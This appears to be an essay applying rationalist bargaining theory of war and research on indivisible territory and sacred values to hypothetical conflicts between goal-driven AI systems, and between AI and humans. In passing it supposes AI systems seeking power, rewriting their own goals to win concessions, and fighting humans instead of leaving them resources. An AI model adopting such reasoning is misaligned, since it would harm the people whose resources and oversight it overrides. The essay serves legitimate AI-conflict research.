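# Indivisible stakes as a cause of war between AI systems with expansive goals

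## Why rational rivals should settle, and how an indivisible stake could stop them

A disputed stake is indivisible if no available way of dividing it gives every party at least what it expects to get from fighting. A throne is the usual example, because two claimants cannot both sit on it. Political scientists list indivisible stakes among the possible reasons why rational parties might fight a war even though they know how much it would destroy. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety apply this explanation to AI systems that pursue their own goals and are powerful enough to fight each other, or humans, for resources such as energy, computers or land.

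Two AI systems with expansive goals can still have something to negotiate about, even if each has a use for everything there is. A little mathematics shows why, and it also helps identify the disputes in which they would have nothing to negotiate about.

### The bargaining model of war

Two AI systems, A and B, dispute one unit of resources. They can agree on a division, or they can fight, in which case the winner takes whatever the war leaves. A wins with probability p (the winning chance), and fighting destroys a fraction d of the disputed resources (the war loss). *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the model in this form for two states that quarrel over territory, but the model does not depend on the parties being states.

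A and B also need a way to compare a sure share with a gamble. Economists use a utility function, a numerical scale of how much an agent values outcomes, such that the agent prefers the option with the higher average utility. This average weights each outcome by its probability, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of lecture slides on the model, calls it "expected utility". In the simplest case, utility is proportional to amount. Half the unit is then worth half as much as the whole, and an agent has no preference between a sure half and a coin toss for everything.

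If A fights, it ends up with 1 − d when it wins and with nothing when it loses. On average that comes to p(1 − d) + (1 − p) × 0, or just p(1 − d). So A will accept any share of at least p(1 − d), and will fight if B offers less. B wins with probability 1 − p, and by the same reasoning it accepts any share of at least (1 − p)(1 − d). Whatever A doesn't get goes to B, so a share x for A suits both when

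p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

Subtract the left end from the right and p cancels, which leaves d. The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions that both parties prefer to war, and its width is exactly the fraction that the war would have destroyed. (At the two ends one party merely breaks even.)

Now let p = 0.5 and d = 0.2. Each system expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from a war, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 and B the rest. An even split gives each of them 0.1 more than it expects from fighting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* introduces the model with the same figures, but gives the range as p(1 − d) to (1 − p)(1 − d), and here both expressions equal 0.4. This is a slip, because the second expression is B's minimum share. A's maximum is 1 minus that share, or 0.6.

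A difference in strength shifts the range of acceptable settlements but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of winning drops to 0.3, A will accept as little as 0.24 and B will insist on at least 0.56, so A's share can fall anywhere from 0.24 to 0.44. That range is still 0.2 wide. The starting division affects only which side, if either, would rather fight than keep what it has. If A already controls 0.3 of the unit in the original example, it would rather fight than keep that share, but B can prevent war by giving it another 0.1. If A controls 0.5, neither side has a reason to attack.

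Hard bargaining doesn't eliminate the range of peaceful settlements either. In Powell's version, B makes an offer that A can accept or answer with war. B's best offer is the least that A will accept, which is 0.4, and B keeps 0.6. A does no better than it would in a war, and B gets everything saved by avoiding one. The split may be unfair, but neither side would gain by fighting.

### If a better deal exists, why fight?

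Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that a theory of war must explain what kept rational leaders from reaching a settlement that both sides would have preferred. He set aside leaders who misjudge the costs of war or leave them to their soldiers and citizens, and focused on those who start wars after weighing what they themselves stand to lose. A common explanation of such wars was that both sides expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Fearon objected that this can be true even when some settlement would suit both sides better, so the explanation is incomplete.

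In his example, two people can either divide $100 in any way they agree on or each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. This range is $40 wide, twice what the figures for A and B would suggest, because each person pays a separate $20, whereas the damage from the war between A and B is taken out of the prize only once.

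The result depends on three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the parties' estimates of it differ. Neither party can prefer a 50% chance of winning the whole stake to a guaranteed half of it. And the parties must be able to divide the stake as finely as they like.

Fearon considers none of these very strong, and caution widens the range further. If A and B valued a share at its square root, so that each additional bit was worth less than the one before, each would accept as little as 0.2 to avoid war, and both would accept any split that gave A between 0.2 and 0.8. A party that liked risk could narrow the range or eliminate it. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, though he allows that Hitler may have been one. AI systems might be less cautious than heads of state, depending on how much more they value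 a larger share.

He finds three explanations that pass the test. One is private information, together with a reason to misrepresent it. If A and B were each certain of victory, each would expect 0.8 from a war, and no division gives both of them that much. Two rational parties with the same evidence should agree about p, so such a disagreement must come from something only one of them knows. They can't reliably resolve it by telling each other what they know, because each gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is.

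Another is a commitment problem, in which both parties prefer an agreement to war but at least one would later gain by breaking it. Suppose B can foresee that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The least B would accept will then fall from 0.4 to 0.08. A cannot bind itself not to exploit its new strength, so B may do better to fight now, while the odds are even.

The remaining explanation is an indivisible stake.

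### When no division falls inside the range

If A and B cannot divide the unit, A's share must be either 0 or 1, and both lie outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Whichever system would get nothing from peace expects 0.4 from fighting, so it fights.

If the stake comes in equal lumps, whether the rivals can divide it without fighting depends on the number of lumps and on how destructive a war would be. Two lumps can be divided, since one each is in the middle of the range that both sides would accept. With three, A can have a third or two thirds, and both are outside the range. Seven can be divided, because three sevenths is about 0.43, which is inside it. But if the war destroyed only 2 per cent of the unit, the range would run from 0.49 to 0.51, and no division of seven lumps would fall within it. The range narrows as war becomes less destructive, which is why Fearon says that it takes "small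 costs for fighting and bad luck" to make war over such a stake rational.

Losses beyond the stake itself also affect whether rivals fight. If fighting cost each person $60 instead of $20 in the $100 example, a war would be worth −$10 to each, and either would rather let the other have all the money than fight for it. A and B would never concede in this way, because the loser of their war forfeits only the stake, so any chance of winning is better than none. This makes peace harder to reach in their case than it would be if war carried other losses.

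Fearon's examples of indivisible issues are abortion in domestic politics and which prince should sit on the Spanish throne in the eighteenth or nineteenth century. He calls neither wholly convincing. Most disputes between states, he argues, have many dimensions and so allow many settlements. States can also pay each other or link one dispute to another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Where an issue has only two possible outcomes, the parties can alternate between them or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts.

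Fearon suspects that most stakes that look indivisible could be divided, and that one should ask what prevents the parties from creating a settlement in between. A dispute over the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, for example, yet the two candidates could in principle have reigned in alternate years. Fearon supposes that nobody thought of this. It would have broken so many conventions that no government could have made it work at home, but that obstacle lies in domestic politics and has little to do with the throne itself. In his article's abstract, he counts "essentially just two mechanisms" by which rational rivals end up at war, and indivisible stakes are no longer among them. Powell went further, arguing that some agreement, such as a lottery over the stake, is always better for both sides than war, so the difficulty is getting them to keep it.

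### Why the explanation has come back for AI systems

Fearon's reassurance rests largely on facts about states, which care about many things at once and nearly always own something outside the dispute that they can offer in exchange. Some of the AI systems that people imagine are simpler and have an expansive goal, meaning one that more resources always serve better. For instance, a system that aims to store as many copies of a file as it can has a use for every additional disk, and for the metal and electricity to make more disks.

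Other kinds of goals can also lead an AI system to seek power and resources. Goldstein repeats an argument familiar in AI safety, that an AI system will be better able to promote almost any goal if it has more power, autonomy and resources. A system could in principle stop seeking more once it has what it needs to meet its goal, but a system with an expansive goal never reaches that point.

The usual remedies look weaker when two systems with expansive goals, A and B, can reach the same resources. If the stake is everything within reach, little remains outside it to offer as compensation, and a system with a single goal has no second concern to trade against the first. However, the obstacle that Fearon blames most would probably be missing, since A and B have no voters or courtiers who would reject an odd arrangement.

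Expansive goals don't by themselves make a stake indivisible. A and B in the running example already have such goals. Their utility rises with every additional bit of the unit and never levels off, yet each prefers a sure 0.5 to a war worth 0.4. To refuse half, an agent would need a goal that makes half the resources worth much less than half as much as the whole, and an unlimited appetite for resources doesn't by itself imply a goal of that shape. Arguments that go straight from "it wants all the resources" to "it cannot share them" leave out the need for such a goal.

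Research on conflict between AI systems has mostly studied the broader problem of bargaining failure, where parties miss a deal that would have benefited both. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* takes this problem from two research agendas, Jesse Clifton's from 2019 and one by Allan Dafoe and colleagues from 2020. It gives reasons why such failures might persist even between superintelligent systems that pursue what their developers want, and argues that the developers may be well placed to prevent them.

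Goldstein asks which of the standard causes of war would be especially active between AI and humanity. He chooses information failures, power shifts and missing focal points, but not indivisible stakes. Focal points are customary stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, that help enemies keep a war limited.

### A textbook version

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a 2025 university textbook by Dan Hendrycks, director of the research organisation Center for AI Safety, discusses indivisible stakes. Its section on conflict introduces bargaining with a lawsuit. A customer who tripped in a shop has a 60 per cent chance of winning $40,000 from the owner, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. The customer expects to gain $14,000 by going to court and the owner expects to lose $34,000, so both would prefer any settlement between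 those amounts.

Hendrycks then classifies the things that can spoil such a bargain. He treats misinformation and disinformation as information problems, and power shifts, first-strike advantages and indivisible issues as commitment problems. Including indivisible issues is odd given the book's own definition of a commitment problem, in which agents cannot reliably commit to an agreement, or may even have incentives to break it. He says only that some goods are "all or nothing". In one of his examples, two friends both want the last jacket in a shop, and neither has made a promise that the other might doubt. Powell argues for this classification at length, but the textbook adopts it without giving the argument.

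Hendrycks allows that a side payment, which gives the party that goes without the disputed good something else of value, can sometimes resolve the matter. He cites the $20 million that the United States offered Spain for the Philippines as a success, and the Munich Agreement, under which Britain and France let Hitler annex parts of Czechoslovakia, as a failure. Neither example fits well, because the money for the Philippines settled a war that the two countries had already fought, and Hitler received territory at Munich, which was what he was demanding. Hendrycks also says that a side payment works only if it is worth more than the good, but a smaller payment can be enough. If A took the whole unit, B would need only something worth 0.4 to it, since that is all it could expect from a war.

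In the AI example in Hendrycks's textbook, the stake is a very powerful AI training system whose owner will eventually be able to dominate the world. If the parties split its computing power, each portion might be no better than the systems they already had, so it could be rational for them to fight over the whole. This is a plausible kind of indivisibility, because dividing the stake destroys its value. But the parties in the example are would-be owners fighting over an AI system. The textbook doesn't describe two AI systems that go to war because of their goals.

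*Conflict*, a page of review questions on the AI Safety Book's companion website, lists issue indivisibility as one of three factors that might lead AI agents to fight each other, or humans, instead of negotiating. The page covers this in a single line without a worked example, so readers have to construct their own to see whether A and B could end up in such a war.

An indivisible stake can be blamed for a war between A and B only if every way of settling fails. We can check these in order and stop if one works. We first ask whether A and B could divide the stake, and then whether a split would serve their goals, since an even split is no use to a system that gets nothing from half the stake. If no split suits both, they could compensate the one that goes without, or hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would, without the destruction. Either method leaves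 one of them without the stake, so we must also ask whether that system would abide by the result while it could still fight. A and B might also avoid having a loser by building a single successor that pursues a combination of their goals.

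## Telling a stake that cannot be split from one that is only claimed to be

Suppose B offers A half of a disputed resource and A replies that it needs the whole thing. The resource might be physically indivisible, since a machine cut in two may not run at all. But electricity and disk space can be divided into small amounts, so if A refuses half of those, either it really has no use for half or it says so because it hopes to get more.

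Land disputes between people raise the same question. Land can be divided on a map, yet some parties have gone to war rather than accept a division. To explain this, the political scientist Ron Hassner points to what people believe about holy places. Two other political scientists, Stacie Goddard and Monica Duffy Toft, point respectively to the arguments leaders use while they bargain and to the fear that a group or state will not survive the loss of territory.

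### Holy ground

The Temple Mount in Jerusalem, which Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif, is the usual example of a stake that is hard to split. Jews revere it as the site of their ancient Temple, and al-Aqsa mosque stands there today. Hassner argues that negotiation and compromise cannot resolve a conflict over such a place. Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, reports two features that Hassner finds in these places. Once believers recognise a divine presence somewhere, the place stays holy, so neither side can wait for the other to lose interest. The place also has definite boundaries, so negotiators can't redraw it to fit an agreement.

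Breger (2021) describes people on both sides in Jerusalem who think that anything less than absolute control of a place is worth nothing. Some feel that the mere presence of the other side takes away the place's holiness. For someone who feels this way, half of the Temple Mount is worth far less than half as much as the whole.

Sosis, an anthropologist, accepts that shrines are generally indivisible, but he thinks scholars have wrongly extended the idea to sacred land. A holy city or country has vague edges, and people live ordinary lives in it. He argues that believers distinguish the ideal land, which they will not divide, from the physical land, which they can. During his fieldwork in the Israeli town of Tzfat, residents told him that the holy people buried there and in neighbouring Meron protected both towns from attack. In August 2002 a suicide bomber killed nine bus passengers at the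 Meron junction. When Sosis went back, the same people told him that the junction lay outside Meron's historical borders.

Gaza is better evidence because a government gave something up there. According to Sosis, successive Israeli governments from 1972 on proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel. Israel handed governance of Gaza to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and removed the remaining settlers in 2005. Gaza was perhaps never as holy as Jerusalem, but a reader could not have told that from the proclamations.

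Even the Temple Mount could be shared in ways other than dividing the land. ICERMediation's *The Need for a Conflict Assessment Concerning the Sacred Esplanade of Jerusalem* describes a proposal that Professor Ruth Lapidoth made during the Camp David negotiations to divide sovereignty over the site by function, so that different parties could hold different powers over the same ground. ICERMediation adds that the negotiators had no authority to interpret religious rules in favour of peace. If that was the obstacle, negotiators with that authority might have been able to agree on a division.

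Religious rules about the site have also changed. Moment's *The Trouble With Holiness* explains that Jewish law had kept Jews off the Mount for centuries, in case they stepped into the inner sanctum by mistake. Most still obeyed in 1967, which made it easier for two religions to revere the same ground. But more and more rabbis now encourage Jews to go up, and the number of Jewish visitors has risen from a few hundred a year to many thousands. The site has become harder to share even though it is physically unchanged.

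Goddard's *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy* offers a theory of changes of this sort. Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009) quotes her as calling indivisible territory a "social construct". She argues that leaders choose their justifications to gain an advantage in bargaining, but that the choice has unintended effects. Some justifications make sense to the other side and let each party recognise the other's claim as legitimate, while others lock leaders into positions where they can recognise only their own. So a bargaining position can become a real obstacle to agreement. A leader who calls a city "eternally ours" to win a concession may find that his supporters won't let him trade it away.

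Toft argues, in a passage Sosis quotes, that it makes no practical difference whether people constructed an indivisibility or found it in nature, unless what they constructed is easy to alter. She is right that a constructed indivisibility may be no easier to settle. But its origin matters when judging whether a claim of indivisibility is true, because if the bargaining produced the obstacle, records from before the bargaining should show that the party was content with less.

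### Homelands and precedents

*Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* (Toft, 2001) argues that a homeland is part of an ethnic group's identity, which the group cannot exchange. In her account, a state cares more about its physical survival, and it will refuse to give up even worthless land if it fears that other groups will demand the same. She expects war when a group demands full independence and the state fears that others will follow.

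She tested the part about groups on 207 ethnic groups in conflict with their states, scoring the worst rebellion by each between 1985 and 1998 from 0 (none) to 7 (protracted civil war). Groups that formed a majority in one region averaged 2.78. Groups concentrated in a region where they were a minority averaged 1.17, scattered groups 0.66 and urban groups 0.33.

This fits her theory, but it doesn't show that the land was indivisible. A group that is a majority in its region can also raise more fighters, as Toft points out, and strength alone shifts the bargaining range but doesn't eliminate it. Her statistics are even less informative about the fear of precedents. Groups in states with three or more regional groups rebelled slightly more, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Toft attributes this to the data, because 91 per cent of the groups in it lived in such states.

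She relies more on a comparison of Tatarstan and Chechnya, two republics inside Russia that had pressed for more independence since 1991 and mattered to the oil industry. Tatars were 48.5 per cent of Tatarstan's population, and most Tatars lived elsewhere. Their leader, Mintimer Shamiyev, talked about economics, and the republic signed a treaty with Moscow in February 1994. In Chechnya, about 715,000 of the roughly one million people were Chechens. Their leader, Dzhokhar Dudayev, talked about three hundred years of bloodshed and declared a separate state. Russia sent in troops in December 1994.

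Goddard could explain the same outcomes by what the two leaders said. Toft answers that Shamiyev spoke as he did because he had a great many Russians to represent. That is plausible, but the two cases differ both in their populations and in what their leaders said, so comparing them can't settle the question.

Moscow politicians' statements were a poor guide to what they would accept. In March 1992, during the quarrel with Tatarstan, Russia's vice president declared that the division of Russia would mean "death to the whole world". Two years later Moscow agreed to a treaty and let Tatarstan sell half of its oil wealth. Russia kept the territory, so events did not strictly contradict him, but the two sides had always had plenty of other things they could share.

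On Chechnya, President Yeltsin asked parliament to consider the "domino effect" if one republic were allowed to leave. The running example can show how such a fear could cause a war. Suppose A has other rivals, and any concession to B would encourage them to take things worth 0.3 from A elsewhere, while fighting B would deter them. A expects 0.4 from war, so it now needs a share of at least 0.7 to prefer peace, but B will let it have no more than 0.6. No split is acceptable to both, although the unit is still as divisible as before. The same is true whenever the loss from precedent is greater than the war loss of 0.2.

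The solution in such a case is to keep the concession from becoming a precedent. Toft suggests that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev could have let the Baltic republics go on the ground that the Soviet Union had annexed them by force, a ground no other union republic could claim. A state with only two national groups rarely has this problem, which is how she explains the peaceful break-up of Czechoslovakia. By the same reasoning, if A and B are the only powerful systems, neither can plausibly claim that a concession would set a precedent.

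Yeltsin's words also don't prove that fear of precedent caused the war. According to an essay in Boston Review, the head of Russia's Security Council hoped that a victorious war would rescue Yeltsin. A leader who went to war for that reason would also have told parliament that the country's survival was at stake.

It is just as hard to tell from the later fighting whether Russia's stake in Chechnya could be split. *The War in Chechnya and its Aftermath* (Oxford University Press) recounts how Chechen fighters seized a hospital in southern Russia in June 1995 and Moscow soon agreed to peace talks. Peace accords followed in 1996. In August 1999 armed men crossed from Chechnya into neighbouring Dagestan, the episode that opens Derluguian's *Che Guevaras in Turbans*, and Russia went to war again the next month. Moscow had tolerated a settlement for three years, but perhaps only because fighting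 had become too great a burden. By 2001 Toft thought Russia faced no other serious independence movement and should let Chechnya go. The war continued anyway, and she mentions other reasons for it, including a sense of betrayal in the army.

### Offers of money for sacred things

If a party refuses a deal only because it wants a better one, improving the deal should weaken its opposition. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this with Israelis and Palestinians. They asked members of three groups to react to hypothetical peace deals that each required a painful compromise on a disputed issue. They classed as moral absolutists those who refused to trade the issue away however much their people stood to gain. The others also opposed compromise, but might accept it if the gain were large enough.

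A random third of each group heard the basic deal. Another third heard the same deal with a material benefit added. The rest heard a deal in which the other side gave up something it held sacred, a concession the researchers designed to bring no material benefit. The table gives one example for each group.

| Group | People | Absolutists | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
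| Israeli settlers | 601 | 46% | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Palestinian refugees | 535 | About 80% | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Palestinian students | 719 | 54% | Israel pays each family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

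The material benefit reduced anger and support for violence among the settlers and students who weren't absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it increased both among absolutists in all three groups. The symbolic concession instead roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust, and it cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers to a quarter. The refugees' odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack also fell by about half. Respondents did not think the symbolic deals were more likely to succeed, so greater confidence in peace does not explain the change.

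The deals were hypothetical, so nobody had to turn down real money. Earlier laboratory experiments, mostly on American students, had found that people modify such commitments fairly easily, and some researchers concluded that the values were only "pseudosacred". Ginges and colleagues have an advantage because they asked people about land and rights that were central to their own lives. But people who get angry about an offer in a survey may not be willing to fight over it.

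Later results are mostly similar, though they come largely from the same researchers. According to Edge's *How Words Could End a War*, these researchers surveyed nearly 4,000 Palestinians and Israelis between 2004 and 2008. E-International Relations describes a 2010 study of Iranians who considered their country's right to a nuclear programme sacred. They were more violently opposed to giving it up when the deal included economic aid or lighter sanctions. Scott Atran, writing for the Library of Social Science (2016), also reports work in Indonesia, India and Afghanistan, but says only that offers of money "can backfire", not that they usually do.

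*Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, an Israeli study, examined the effect of telling people what they would lose if conflict continued, which is also an appeal to consequences. A warning about a future threat to democracy could change attitudes among non-religious Israelis. The study offered nobody money for a sacred value, so it is not a failed replication, but it suggests that arguments about losses can work on some people when they would lose something else they care about.

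A party can sincerely refuse to sell a stake that could still be divided. The absolutists were not simply bluffing, because a negotiator who is holding out for more doesn't get angrier when the offer improves. But they softened towards the same territorial compromise when the other side gave something up. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman whom Ginges and colleagues quote, said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating the right of return. Atran and Robert Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, recall that the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat said Israel had been taboo for his people and later called his own peace mission there sacred.

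An expansive goal does not imply that A would take offence at a payment. But if A did refuse one, B should check whether it had offered the wrong thing before concluding that no settlement exists.

### When it pays to demand everything

A and B have a more ordinary reason to distrust each other's claims. Suppose A values every share in proportion to its size and could get an even split. A could gain an extra 0.1 by lying that any share below 0.6 is useless to it. If B believes the lie, it will concede 0.6, because it expects only 0.4 from war.

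Claiming to need the whole unit is riskier. If B believes the claim, it expects nothing from peace and 0.4 from war, so it fights, and A ends up with 0.4 on average instead of 0.5. This larger lie helps A only if war would also hurt B in other ways. If fighting also caused B a loss of 0.5 outside the dispute, war would be worth −0.1 to B, and B would rather give up the whole unit. A would then double its share by lying. If A can withdraw the claim before fighting starts, it risks little by making it.

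B should therefore learn very little from the claim. Imagine 100 systems in A's position, of which 10 really need the whole. All 10 say they do, and so do 72 of the other 90. Hearing the claim raises the chance that A needs the whole from 10 per cent to 10 in 82, or about 12 per cent.

B therefore faces a tradeoff that Powell describes for states. A is more likely to accept a larger offer, but a larger offer leaves B with less, so B's best offer usually carries some risk of war. Better evidence about A's needs would reduce that risk.

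### What B can check

B can start with A's history. If A once ran on three tenths of a similar unit and got useful work out of it, then a part is worth something to A. Israel's withdrawal from Gaza and Russia's treaty with Tatarstan are evidence of this kind. But a party may accept a part only until it is strong enough to take the rest, as Chechnya shows, so B should also look at what A did with its share. If A used the resources to pursue its goal, it was getting some value from them, but if it only built weapons, it may have been waiting to take the rest.

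B can also test a rival by improving its offer in steps, so that one with modest demands settles early and a more demanding one holds out. Powell reads British and French policy towards Hitler in the 1930s this way. Each concession was meant to satisfy him, and after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that it was dealing with someone whose demands it was not willing to meet. The drawback of this approach was that some of the concessions made Germany stronger.

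B can also compare A's demands before and after the cost of war changes. If d rises from 0.2 to 0.6, each system expects only 0.2 from fighting, and an A that values parts of the stake should lower its demands. An A that gets nothing from a part has no lower demand to make. But a bluffer that knows this may hold its demands where they were. Suppose B offers half, and A thinks that if it refuses, B will either raise the offer to 0.6 or fight. Since A expects 0.2 from war, an A that values parts gains by refusing if it puts the chance of a better offer above three quarters. So a refusal is strong evidence that A gets nothing from a part only when A had good reason to believe that B wouldn't improve its offer.

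An AI system may be able to check another's claim that a stake cannot be split by reading the other's objective, which nobody can do with a prime minister. Suppose A is the system that wants to store as many copies of a file as possible, and it tells B that half of the disks would be worthless to it. B could see from the objective that this is false, because the objective counts copies and half of the disks can hold many. But A could show B a false document. Even a genuine one may not describe what A pursues, if A learned its goal in training and that goal differs from what its designers wrote down. B would need to confirm that the objective it was reading actually governed A's choices.

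The date when A adopted its goal also matters. If records show that A valued parts of the stake until talks with B began, and then changed its goal so that only the whole would count, B has good reason to suspect that A made the change to get a better deal. Goddard makes this point about leaders and their rhetoric, but A's case is more extreme because A may be able to rewrite what it wants as well as what it says. B still can't dismiss the new goal as a bluff. If the change is real, A will refuse half, and if B has made the same change, the two hold incompatible commitments. Since A could recently have accepted a share, restoring its earlier goal may be a way out. Rewarding A for the change would give every later rival a reason to copy it.

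## Testing whether the goal rules out every split

Suppose B has read A's objective, confirmed that it governs A's choices, and learned that A wants as much of the unit as it can get. B still can't tell from this whether A would accept half, because two systems that both want the whole unit can value half of it very differently.

### Four kinds of goal

War offers A an even chance of getting 0.8 or nothing. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the war is worth half the utility that A gets from 0.8. The smallest share A will accept is the smallest one that gives it at least that much utility. Economists call this share the certainty equivalent of the gamble. If A's and B's certainty equivalents add up to 1 or less, some split suits both systems. Otherwise no split does, even if the unit is as divisible as electricity.

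The table shows results for four kinds of goal, with the threshold goal set at two levels. In each row, A and B have the same kind of goal.

| Goal | Utility of a share x | Value of war | Smallest acceptable share | A's share in a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | x | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Diminishing returns | √x | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Increasing returns | x² | 0.32 | 0.57 | None |
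| Threshold at 0.6 | 1 from 0.6 upwards, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | None |
| Threshold at 0.45 | 1 from 0.45 upwards, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

With increasing returns, each additional bit of the unit is worth more than the one before. The winner's 0.8 has a utility of 0.64, so an even chance of it is worth 0.32, while a sure half is worth only 0.25. Each system therefore needs about 0.57, and there isn't enough for both. (A lottery for the whole unit would still suit both better than war.)

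Two systems that each need 0.6 are in the same position for a different reason. Anything less is useless to them, and war at least offers each an even chance of success, since the 0.8 it leaves is more than the winner needs. If each needs only 0.45, an even split satisfies both. A split can also satisfy unequal thresholds, such as 0.7 and 0.25. If both needed 0.9, even the winner of a war would fail, so neither would have any reason to start one.

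Squaring the share is a fairly extreme assumption. If utility is the share raised to a lower power, an even split still works up to a power of about 1.47, where half is worth 36 per cent as much as the whole. So a goal can have moderately increasing returns and still allow a settlement.

Both systems must also have such goals for a split to be ruled out in this example. If A squares its share and B's goal is proportional, A needs at least 0.57 and B at least 0.40, so both would accept any split that gives A between 0.57 and 0.60. Unequal strength can also make a split possible. If both squared their shares but A had a 95 per cent chance of winning, A would need 0.78 and B only 0.18. A more destructive war can have the same effect. Once fighting destroys about 30 per cent of the unit, even two evenly matched systems with squared goals prefer half each to war.

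### Why half might be worth much less than half

Matter and energy can be divided into small amounts, and there are many galaxies to split between rivals. The system that stores copies of a file can fit about half as many on half the disks. If it picks whichever option gives the most copies on average, its goal is proportional, and it has a bargaining range with any rival of the same kind. A system whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible has slightly diminishing returns, because later digits take more computation than earlier ones.

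Increasing returns must come from some other source, such as a large overhead. Suppose A must spend 0.3 of the unit on a factory before it can produce anything, and only what remains counts towards its goal. If war destroys 0.2, winning leaves A with 0.5 to use. At even odds the war is therefore worth 0.25 to A, and it needs a share of 0.55 to do as well in peace. B needs the same, so no split works. In general, whatever the odds, a split is possible only if each side's overhead is no larger than the war loss. But A and B might be able to share a factory. If each contributed half of the 0.3, each would need a share of only 0.40.

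A project of minimum size can produce a threshold. If A wants only the answer to one enormous calculation that takes 0.6 of the unit's energy, a share of 0.59 is worth nothing to A. The threshold is real only if no arrangement avoids it, such as A running the calculation over a longer period with less power, or B letting A use the whole unit first.

Control over a whole region can also be worth more than control over two halves, because neighbours who distrust each other have to guard the border and a sole owner doesn't. If A and B would each have to use 0.15 of the unit for guards for as long as the other existed, peace would use up 0.3 in total and war only 0.2. This is as much a problem of trust as of goals. A goal can also require sole control directly, for instance if A wants a certain computation never to run anywhere, although such a goal is close to plain hostility towards whoever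 might run it.

Dependence on a rival, by contrast, can make an AI prefer a split to owning everything. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and an AI that divide one unit of resources. The AI's output is proportional to its share, but it falls to some fraction of that if humans get too little to maintain the labour and infrastructure the AI relies on. If that fraction is a half and humans need 0.1, an AI that took everything would produce half of what it could without this dependence, while one that left humans 0.1 would produce 90 per cent. An AI that wanted as much output as possible would therefore prefer to leave humans that share. The same would be true of A if B made chips that A couldn't make for itself.

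### When war would destroy very little

So far A and B have agreed about the odds. Let p_A be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and p_B be B's estimate of its own. With proportional goals, A insists on p_A(1 − d) and B on p_B(1 − d), so a split that suits both exists only if

(p_A + p_B)(1 − d) ≤ 1.

When d is 0.2, the two estimates can add up to as much as 1.25. Each system could put its own chances at 62 per cent, which can't be true of both, and they would still find a split that both preferred to war. When d is 0.001, the estimates can add up to no more than 1.001, so the systems would fight if each thought it had a 51 per cent chance.

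A war loss this small is plausible if the stake is large enough. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a large portion of the observable universe could be colonised by building and launching a single self-replicating space probe. If A and B fought over who would launch it, they might ruin most of the Earth and still leave nearly all of the stake untouched. The war would also delay the launch while the expansion of the universe carried distant regions permanently out of reach, but a short delay might lose little of the stake.

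The stake is still divisible. If it consisted of a million galaxies, the range would be 0.001 wide and would contain about a thousand ways of sharing out whole galaxies. Two systems that agreed about the odds could choose any of these. A small disagreement about who would win prevents a settlement, so such a war would belong under private information, the first of Fearon's explanations. Calling it a war over an indivisible stake would wrongly suggest that A and B need a cleverer division, when they would need better evidence about each other's strength.

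The shape of the systems' goals matters more as d shrinks. If both had square-root goals, they could still settle with d at 0.001, even if each believed it had a 70 per cent chance of winning. But while a split was possible at a power of 1.47 with the earlier, larger d, now even very slightly increasing returns, with a power above about 1.001, rule out every split.

The risk that both sides lose everything gives each a reason to avoid war. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that war either destroys both A and B or weakens them so much that someone else takes the whole stake. Then even with d at 0.001, each expects only about 0.45 from fighting. The range is again about 0.1 wide, and each could overrate its chances by five percentage points without starting a war. But this risk helps only if both systems believe in it, and a system that expected to win with a single surprise attack might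 not.

### Insatiable goals

Mohseni finds that human bargaining power shrinks in much the same way. Mohseni measures the damage humans could do if bargaining failed as a fraction of what the AI could produce. If that damage doesn't grow as fast as the AI's capability, the fraction falls towards zero. An AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if the share they need for that is smaller than the fraction they could destroy. If they need a tenth of the resources and could destroy only a hundredth of the AI's output, it would rather fight than give them the tenth. The two sides might still make peace, but on terms that left humans worse off than they were before AI.

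An AI that cares enough about humans could leave them the resources they need, and Mohseni calculates how much care this would take. The AI gives a weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own output. If humans need a tenth of the resources, α must be at least 0.61 when the AI's capability is 10 in the model's units, and at least 0.99 when it is 1,000. Mohseni warns that such figures depend on the units. Whatever the units, the required α approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable, but only if the value it gets from one more unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value humans get. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals and accepts that it could be false. If the AI's goal can be satisfied, the required α levels off below 1.

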